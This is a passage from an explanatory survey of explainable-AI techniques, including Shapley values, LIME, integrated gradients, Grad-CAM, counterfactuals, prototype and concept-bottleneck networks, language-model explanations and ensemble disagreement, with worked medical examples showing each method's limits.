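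For T trees with up to L leaves and D levels, and M inputs, the number of steps falls from the order of TL2ᴹ to TLD². With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, it falls from about 10³⁶ to about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a model of this size took 0.08 seconds.

This speed has probably helped make SHAP popular. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes it as by far the most widely adopted attribution method in the medical literature, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* finds that it dominates research on predicting complications of anaesthesia. Doctors usually see the values as a waterfall chart, in which bars lead from the average prediction to the patient's own. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows one for a heart patient assessed by a random forest. The patient's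 type of chest pain contributes −0.15 to the predicted probability, and the slope of one segment of the heart tracing contributes +0.14. The −0.15 means that this type of chest pain lowered the prediction compared with the average over the patients in the data, not that chest pain protects the heart.

For boosted trees, SHAP values are often in log-odds, like the contributions in an explainable boosting machine, so they can't be read as percentage points. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* reports SHAP values carefully. It states that they are in log-odds, compares their ranking of inputs with one from a different method, and describes them as properties of the model, not of the biology.

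### Correlated inputs

The Shapley formula does not define v(S), the prediction when some inputs are unknown. Researchers use two definitions, which give different values when inputs are correlated.

Suppose half of all patients have low oxygen, half breathe fast, and 90% of those who breathe fast have low oxygen. The model uses only oxygen, predicting a 50% risk if it is low and 10% if it is normal. A patient has both signs. What should the prediction be if we know only that this patient breathes fast?

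The marginal approach fills in the missing oxygen value from patients drawn at random, however they breathe, which gives 30%. The conditional approach draws only from patients who also breathe fast, which gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. The attributions differ accordingly:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither known | 30% | 30% |
| With breathing rate only | 30% | 46% |
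| With oxygen only | 50% | 50% |
| With both | 50% | 50% |
| **Attribution to oxygen** | 20 points | 12 points |
| **Attribution to breathing rate** | 0 points | 8 points |

Both columns follow the Shapley formula exactly. Breathing rate gets a nonzero conditional value, even though the model never uses it, because it carries information about oxygen. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead.

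The marginal approach has a different fault. It combines values from different people, so it can produce patients who could not exist, such as one whose lower blood pressure reading is above the upper one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model must then extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. The attributions therefore depend partly on untested predictions that no real patient would receive.

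Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They used data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years, with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was not. A bank customer who wants to know what the bank's model responded to needs marginal values. An auditor might prefer conditional values, since they can show that a model is using other inputs as a stand-in for something it is not supposed to use, such as race.

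Chen and colleagues tested each approach on a task that suited it. For loan applicants, they replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, starting with the inputs that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction falls when the input is replaced with its average. For the other test, they took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped as redundant.

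A study that reports SHAP values may have used either approach. Lundberg and Lee defined the values conditionally but suggested estimating them as if the inputs were independent, which yields marginal values. TreeSHAP also comes in two versions. The path-dependent version approximates the conditional approach, using the counts of training patients at each branch, as described above. It captures correlations only through the tests in the trees, so it would assign breathing rate a value of zero in the example, where no tree tests it. The background version takes missing values from a chosen set of patients and gives marginal values. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), its computation in the standard software grows with the number of patients to be explained times the number in the background set, though newer algorithms avoid this.

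Inputs in hospital data are usually correlated. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives the example of creatinine and eGFR, two measures of kidney function, and warns that SHAP can divide credit between them arbitrarily. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping correlated inputs and reporting a single value for each group. It also suggests recalculating the values on resampled records and reporting how much they vary, which can be a lot when the outcome is rare.

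### Why an attribution is not a cause

Neither kind of Shapley value shows what would happen if a doctor treated the patient. Suppose a model adds 15 points to the predicted risk of patients on a ventilator, because patients who need one are usually very ill. Switching off the ventilator would lower the predicted risk but might kill the patient. Similarly, if a model predicts that a pump will fail and the prediction is attributed mostly to vibration, the vibration may come from a worn bearing. Mounting the pump on rubber would reduce the vibration and the predicted risk, but would not repair the bearing.

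The marginal approach is also called "interventional", which makes it easy to mistake its attributions for causal effects. The intervention changes a number in the model's input, not anything about the patient. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy.

An input can get a nonzero attribution even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses cases in which a measurement has two causes, the outcome of interest and something unrelated to it. Suppose infection and recent exercise both raise body temperature but are unrelated to each other. A good model will learn to give less weight to a high temperature after exercise, so "recent exercise" will get a negative attribution. Recent exercise is a useful input here, but a reader could easily conclude from its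 attribution that exercise prevents infection.

An attribution also does not describe the steps of the model's calculation. Marginal Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions, even if their weights and layers differ.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction with a surrogate, a short linear formula fitted to the model's predictions for similar inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's outputs.

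The program first divides the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text, the symptoms in a record or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of copies with random parts switched off and runs the model on each copy. Then it looks for the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with at most K parts in the formula.

For each copy z, f(z) is the model's prediction, and z′ lists which parts are still on. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows. In the result, sneezing and headache might count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue might count against it.

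The user has to choose the width σ, which determines how similar a copy must be to carry much weight. This choice changes the attributions for the model with risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. If all four combinations of known and unknown inputs count equally, the best linear formula gives age 20 points and oxygen 30, the same as the Shapley values. If each unknown input halves a copy's weight, age gets 23 and oxygen 33. If each cuts the weight to a tenth, they get 28 and 38. As σ shrinks further, the numbers approach 30 and 40, which is how far the prediction drops when the model loses only age or only oxygen. These add up to 70 points, although the risk rose by only 50. A narrow width measures the effect of removing one input from this patient's record, while a wide one averages over records with much more missing.

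Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this kind of regression return Shapley values for any number of inputs. Their method, Kernel SHAP, works for any model but is slower than TreeSHAP. With four inputs, a copy with one or three inputs on has a weight of 1/4, and a copy with two on has 1/8. Copies with almost all inputs missing count as much as copies with almost all inputs present, so SHAP values are less local than many users assume.

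The user must also choose the parts and their maximum number, K. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in the chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch of the image is responsible, so switching patches on and off will not reveal the reason. If the model's predictions are strongly nonlinear even among similar cases, no linear formula will fit them well. The program can measure and report the fit, and a user who sees only the bars should ask for that figure.

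LIME can still expose serious faults. The researchers applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation gave high weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation made it obvious that the classifier would fail on texts without such headers, which its accuracy had not revealed.

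### Integrated gradients

For a deep network, one can use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel becomes slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. These maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

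A gradient can be zero for an input that the prediction depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Likewise, when a network gives a diagnosis a probability close to 1, small changes to the pixels that led to that prediction may hardly affect the output.

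Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x. For pixel i and a network F, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image brightens into the real one. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. In practice, a program calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, and the researchers recommend checking that the sum approximately equals this difference.

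The method explains why the output for this image differs from the output for the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is black, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the image, and these pixels get no attribution however much the network relies on them. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the map could leave out the air around a collapsed lung. Developers can instead use a blurred copy or an average image as the baseline, or average the results over many real images used as baselines. Sarpong and Commey describe drawbacks of several of these alternatives. For instance, the average of a large photo collection is a uniform grey that resembles no real photograph. The path is also a problem, since the half-brightened images along it may be unlike anything in the training data.

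Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective", but they claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the method's uniqueness claims, and they offer four other sets of conditions, each of which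 only integrated gradients satisfies.

The original paper applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions clustered on retinal lesions, positive at the edges and negative inside, and the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the edges. This is plausible, but the map shows only where the attributions are, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not reveal how inputs interact or what logic the network follows. A test on a chemistry network was more conclusive. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from distinguishing such atoms.

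### Grad-CAM

Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map with high numbers where its pattern occurs. Filters in early layers typically respond to edges and spots, and those in later layers to larger structures, such as a dog's ear. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which builds a heatmap from the maps of the last convolutional layer. It uses this layer because the maps still record positions and the filters respond to meaningful patterns.

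The user picks a class, for example "pneumonia", and the program calculates how the network's score y for that class would change with each cell of each map. Averaging these gradients over the Z cells of map k gives the map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j.

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero:

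heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. In a cell where the first map has the value 4 and the second has 1, the heatmap value is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Where they have 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which becomes 0. The program then stretches the heatmap to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

A heatmap's smooth colours suggest more precision than it has. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-by-224-pixel image. A small nodule on a lung scan could fit inside one block. Earlier layers have finer maps, but the researchers found that heatmaps from those layers distinguished classes less well. Besides the class and the layer, somebody has to choose the colour scale, which can make the same values look like a sharp spot or a broad glow.

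A Grad-CAM heatmap shows roughly where the network found patterns that raise the score for a class, but not what those patterns were. If the lower left lung lights up for "pneumonia", the network may have responded to cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart or a tube. The heatmap omits evidence against pneumonia because the method sets negative values to zero. Unlike Shapley values or integrated gradients, the heatmap's values do not add up to the score, so they cannot be used to calculate how much of the prediction comes from the bright region.

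Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps could locate objects in photographs. They drew a box around the brightest region and compared it with a box drawn by people. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. Photographs that the network misclassified, 30% of the total, also count as errors. A heatmap can faithfully explain a prediction and still do badly on this test. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water.

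### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction, rather than giving scores. For someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000, the explanation could be that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations as a way to inform people about automated decisions without describing the model.

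To find one, a program searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the prediction f(x′) is from the desired one, y′, and the second how far the altered case is from the real one. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a starting point for d, dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data and summing the results. With this d, usually only one or two inputs change.

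The distance d determines what counts as a small change. The researchers trained a network to predict the first-year grades of law students from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 had a below-average prediction. When the distance treated a grade point and an exam point as equally large, the smallest change that led to an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, which is far off the scale. With the suggested distance, the smallest change raised the exam score to 34.9 and left the grades the same.

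The counterfactuals for black students included being white, which showed that the network depended on race. Race never appeared in the counterfactuals for white students, even though the same network assessed both groups. The absence of an input from a counterfactual is therefore not evidence that the input didn't matter.

Counterfactuals are also easy to mistake for advice. In a second example, the network predicted diabetes, and one woman's explanation was that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test were 154.3. This assumes that everything else in her record stays the same. A drug that changed her insulin would probably also change her glucose, and might not treat the disease. Wachter and colleagues say that their method uses no causal model. They see it mainly as a way for people to spot wrong data, contest a decision or learn what would get them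 the result they want from the current model.

Even counterfactual explanations need care. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that she would get it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000 and that the offer will still hold when she is 34. Either assumption could be wrong. The researchers plot a random forest in which a counterfactual recommends more working hours, but working slightly more than the recommended number leads to another refusal.

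They propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating when it holds. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the applicant needs savings of 100 marks. The card adds that any larger amount will do, that the advice fails if she opens a checking account, and that a change of job may also alter the result. They have designed a similar card for SHAP, because some of them had proved earlier that SHAP values alone may reveal nothing about how a complex model behaves near the input. For a single decision tree, a program can read the limits of a counterfactual off the path to a leaf. For a forest of 500 trees, it would have to search for a region in which the combined prediction stays the same, and that region may be too small to help the applicant.

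## Deep networks that show cases, concepts, reasons or disagreement

A heatmap shows where a network found evidence but not what it found, so developers have tried to give people more information. Some build networks that compare an image with training examples, or that predict named findings before predicting the disease. Others have a language model write reasons, or train several networks for the same task and show how far their predictions differ.

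### Prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. One of their tests used photographs of 200 bird species. The convolutional layers reduce a photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. A prototype is another list of the same length, and every species has ten. The program measures the distance d between a prototype and each cell, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

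similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite.

The score is about 0.7 when d² is 1 and about 4.6 when d² is 0.01. A species' total is the weighted sum of the similarity scores. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head of that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. If both scores have a weight of 1, as they do at the start of training, they add 10.9 to the woodpecker's total. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

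Training begins by adjusting the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The program penalises wrong classifications, pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that the prototype stands for a real patch the software can display, such as the head of one particular woodpecker. Finally, the program adjusts the weights in the sum. It pushes towards zero the weights that count resemblance to one species' prototype as evidence against other species, so that the network seldom identifies a woodpecker by its lack of resemblance to a sparrow.

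ProtoPNet calculates its predictions from the prototype matches it shows the user, even in an ensemble. Chen and colleagues added together each species' total scores from three ProtoPNets, which raised accuracy. The explanation only became longer, with 30 prototypes per species.

However, ProtoPNet is not fully transparent. People can follow only its last step, because the similarity scores come from convolutional layers with millions of weights. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on such models and found many unsolved problems. A match does not show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture. Some prototypes show only background. One model gave similarity scores between 0.96 and 0.99 to prototypes that look quite unlike the bird to a person. In medical images, the models often learn irrelevant prototypes, and the displayed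 patches can be misaligned with the image. Experts can delete bad prototypes, but only if they can tell what each one stands for. If a patch of a chest X-ray contains a rib, a blood vessel and some cloudy tissue, a radiologist cannot tell which of them produced the match.

### Similar past cases

A retrieval system shows whole cases. It stores a network's internal description of each past scan with the confirmed diagnosis, then finds the stored descriptions closest to that of the new scan. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, which Chen and colleagues consider related to ProtoPNet, the retrieved cases determine the prediction. For example, if four of the five nearest patients had pneumonia, the predicted risk is 80%.

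A hospital can also keep an ordinary network and show five similar cases beside its prediction. The cases are then a post-hoc explanation, because the network would have made the same prediction without them. They can still give the doctor a reason to look again, for example if the network predicts pneumonia with 90% confidence but only one of the five patients had it. Five matching cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prediction and the choice of cases both depend on the network's internal description of the scan. If the network has mistaken a collapsed lung for pneumonia, the cases it finds most similar may well be pneumonia cases. It may also treat two scans as similar because they came from the same scanner.

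### Concepts that a user can correct

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first, g, predicts named concepts from the image x, and the second, f, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). They trained such models on 36,369 knee X-rays to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that included bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had to label the concepts for training, but the model needs no labels for new patients.

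To see how a correction works, suppose the second part is a simple formula:

grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.3 × calcification.

| | Narrowing | Bone spurs | Calcification | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The radiologist sees a 2 for bone spurs, checks the film and finds that the supposed spur is an artefact. She changes the 2 to 0. The program reruns only the second part, and the rounded grade falls from 2 to 1. She does not need to know why the first part detected a spur. A heatmap could have shown her that the edge of the bone mattered, but it would not have let her enter her correction.

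Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could show this. Unlike the simulated user, a real one could make mistakes, such as overwriting a correct value.

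A busy doctor will also check only a few concepts. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) approximate the second part of the model, which predicts the outcome from the concepts, with small decision trees. They use these trees to choose the concepts most worth checking. On four data sets, correcting the chosen concepts significantly improved predictions when only a few corrections were possible.

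Concepts can also make a network rely less on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes in the images between training and test.

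### Information that leaks through the concept scores

Sometimes entering the correct concepts makes the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues saw this when they trained both parts together and gave little weight to concept accuracy. This happens because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this leakage with an outcome that is positive when either of two concepts is present. Suppose concept 1 is absent. The first part might give it a score of 0.1 if concept 2 is also absent, and 0.4 if concept 2 is present. A user will correctly read both scores as "absent". But the second part can learn to predict a negative outcome from 0.1 and a positive one from 0.4, without using the score for concept 2. If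 a user then replaces 0.4 with 0 because concept 1 is absent, the prediction may switch from right to wrong. Training encourages this kind of encoding because it makes the outcome easier to predict and hardly affects the measured accuracy of the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues measure how much a score ĉ reveals about the outcome y beyond what the true concept c reveals:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

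H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and I is how much knowing the score or the concept reduces it. If each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the other, the outcome is positive in three quarters of them and H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. A score that fully determines the outcome removes all of the uncertainty, so its leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

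Accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. On one artificial data set, two models each predicted about 99% of both the concepts and the outcomes correctly. When the researchers then entered the true value of every concept, one model was as accurate as an outcome predictor trained directly on true concepts, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and passing on only yes or no for each concept, but the model then can't use anything outside its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model often needs some leakage to be accurate. For example, a model recognising reptiles from a list without "scales" will do badly unless information about scales leaks through. He calls leakage benign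 if the model still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to predict well when a user has corrected every concept.

Parisini and colleagues give an example in which leakage is harder to accept. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but its concept scores also encode whether the cancer has spread. A doctor reading the concepts would not know that the spread had influenced the recommendation, and she might erase that information by correcting the tumour grade. Espinosa Zarlenga's training could make the correction safer, but the list of concepts would still omit part of the reason for the recommendation. He replies that an incomplete list cannot fully explain the outcome even without leakage. That is true, but a model without leakage at least makes its prediction from what the doctor can see.

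### Reasons in prose

Text can replace a fixed list of concepts. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a text classifier predicts an image's label from a written caption, so the caption determines the prediction. Adding one suitable concept to the captions of images from frequently confused classes raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. However, the concept was taken from the correct class, so a user would already have to know the answer to make the same correction.

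Most written explanations have a looser connection to the prediction. Often a language model describes another model's output from a short table. *Explingo* (2024) gives GPT-4o the name, value and SHAP contribution of the most influential inputs, a note on how to read the table, and a sentence on what the model predicts. The prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) also contains the predicted probability, the average of each input, an explanation of SHAP and formatting rules, and the language model revises its text after feedback on errors. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which concerns energy systems, supplies the prediction, a ranked list of inputs and the direction of each input's influence, but no plots.

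None of these systems gives the language model the trees or weights of the model it describes. Its only information about that model is the table, so any fault in the SHAP values passes into the prose. The language model can also add claims that aren't in the table. If the table lists an oxygen saturation of 90% with a contribution of +1.1, the text might read: "Low oxygen suggests that the lungs are failing, which raises the risk." The table supports the claim about risk but contains nothing about the lungs. *How good is my story?* (2024) calls such additions assumptions and treats them separately from faithfulness, because nobody can check them against the SHAP values.

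Software can avoid this by filling in fixed sentences. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for images, turns the largest positive Shapley values into phrases such as "a large complex structure" and inserts them into a template. The result cannot contain invented causes, but it is less informative because it names shapes without medical meaning and leaves out whatever counted against the prediction.

A language model explains its own answer the same way it produces any text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a doctor asks for a diagnosis and then for the reasons, the model generates the reasons from the case description, the diagnosis and the request. It can reuse internal results from processing the earlier text, but nothing in the procedure ensures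 that the reasons describe how it reached the diagnosis. If the doctor inserted a diagnosis that the model never made, the model would often give plausible reasons for that one too.

If the model writes its reasons first, it generates the diagnosis from both the case and those reasons, so the reasons can influence the result. They may leave out other influences, and only tests can show how faithful they are. Some products generate a long text of reasons but show the user a summary, which is one step further from the calculation.

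### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using ensembles of neural networks to estimate uncertainty as well as to make predictions. Engineers who build such ensembles usually average the predictions and ignore how much they vary. The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design and are trained on the same data, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Their predictions should be similar where the data clearly determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere.

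For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy of a predicted probability p measures its uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard way to divide the uncertainty of an ensemble with M members, whose predictions p₁ to p_M have the average p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement.

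The total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the members plus their disagreement. In these two invented cases, five networks estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour, and the average is 0.70 both times:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scan A:** prediction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
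| **Scan B:** prediction | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The total uncertainty is H(0.70) = 0.88 bits for both scans. Subtracting the members' average uncertainty leaves a disagreement of 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 bits for scan A and 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits for scan B. A doctor who sees only "70%" cannot tell which scan the members disagree on.

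Researchers usually call the members' average uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance or noise in the data, and their disagreement epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. On this reading, about seven in ten scans like A show a tumour, and the doctor needs another kind of test. For scan B, the networks have learned conflicting rules, and more training scans of that kind might resolve the conflict. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that the two quantities measure these two kinds of uncertainty, or that total uncertainty should be split into a sum at all. One reason for caution is that all five networks would also give scan A 0.70 if they had learned the same mistaken rule, and the disagreement would still be 0.

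### Networks that agree and are wrong

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same records, so they can all pick up the same error. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) describes a likely example from skin images. Doctors place a marker beside a lesion they consider worth measuring, yet the model seems to treat the marker as a sign that the lesion is harmless. If every member learns this, they can all confidently miss the same cancer. In experiments with artificial shortcuts, however, *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found that the members sometimes converged and sometimes disagreed on almost every test image.

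*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms, which normally requires a slow physical simulation. In one test crash, nine networks agreed almost perfectly, and the band of two standard deviations around the average was only a few millimetres wide. The band contained the simulated value just 5% of the time, although it should contain about 95% of values if it correctly describes normally distributed errors. The networks shared a bias, so adding more of the same kind would probably have made the average more stable but no more accurate.

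Ensemble members may agree because their training rewarded agreement. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trains the members partly to match one another and proves that this lowers an upper limit on their disagreement.

Language models from different developers also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also found that many of the dangerous errors made by three-model ensembles on medical questions were unanimous.

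### How well disagreement flags errors

Researchers often use the AUROC to test whether disagreement is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Most recent measurements concern segmentation, in which a network outlines organs or tumours on a scan.

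The best results come from *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tested five networks on CT and MRI scans from outside their training data. An outline failed if its overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.7. Between 10% and 23% of outlines failed, and disagreement between the networks detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Small structures are harder to outline, but size alone reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.70, so it does not fully explain the result. The five networks came from cross-validation, in which each trains on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that such a group is not a true deep ensemble, whose members all learn from the same data, so the result may not carry over exactly to deep ensembles.

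*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used a true deep ensemble of three networks and artificially degraded 271 brain scans. Under the strongest blur, disagreement among the networks rose by about 31%, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. Disagreement was therefore a good warning that something was wrong with a scan, but its AUROC for locating errors at individual points within the scan fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. Artificial blur is also a milder test than scans from a new hospital, where scanners and patients differ in many ways at once.

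How useful disagreement is as a signal depends on the kind of error. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found it better than total uncertainty at spotting unfamiliar images, but worse than plain confidence at spotting mistakes on familiar ones. This makes sense, because many mistakes on familiar images are like scan A, where every member is unsure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found disagreement the most reliable signal for unfamiliar images, but notes that the result can depend on how the images differ from the training data. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that the disagreement term is often tiny compared with the members' average uncertainty. When it is, a hospital that monitored only total uncertainty would hardly notice a rise in disagreement.

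Training and running several networks also takes several times as much computation as using one. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) presents a detector that needs only one network and stored statistics about its training data, and reports that it matched a three-network ensemble. Heatmaps seem to be a poor substitute for several networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) added a heatmap-based score to two ordinary measures of uncertainty. For findings that one network had flagged, the AUROC changed by between −0.023 and +0.002 across three collections of X-rays.

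None of these figures shows that doctors catch more errors when they see the disagreement. The method may also look better on segmentation than it would on diagnosis, because an outline involves thousands of separate decisions on which networks can differ, whereas a diagnosis may be a single number.

Disagreement does not show the cause of an error, even when it correctly signals one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares two errors on images of severe diabetic eye disease. In one, the predicted grade was "no disease", and in the other it was one grade too low. The first error is far more dangerous, but the disagreement was nearly the same (0.024 and 0.027). The paper's proposed method, dividing the disagreement among the possible grades, separates the two errors but does not identify anything in the image. The doctor still has to find out whether the problem is a blurred photograph,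 an unusual lesion or something the networks never learned.

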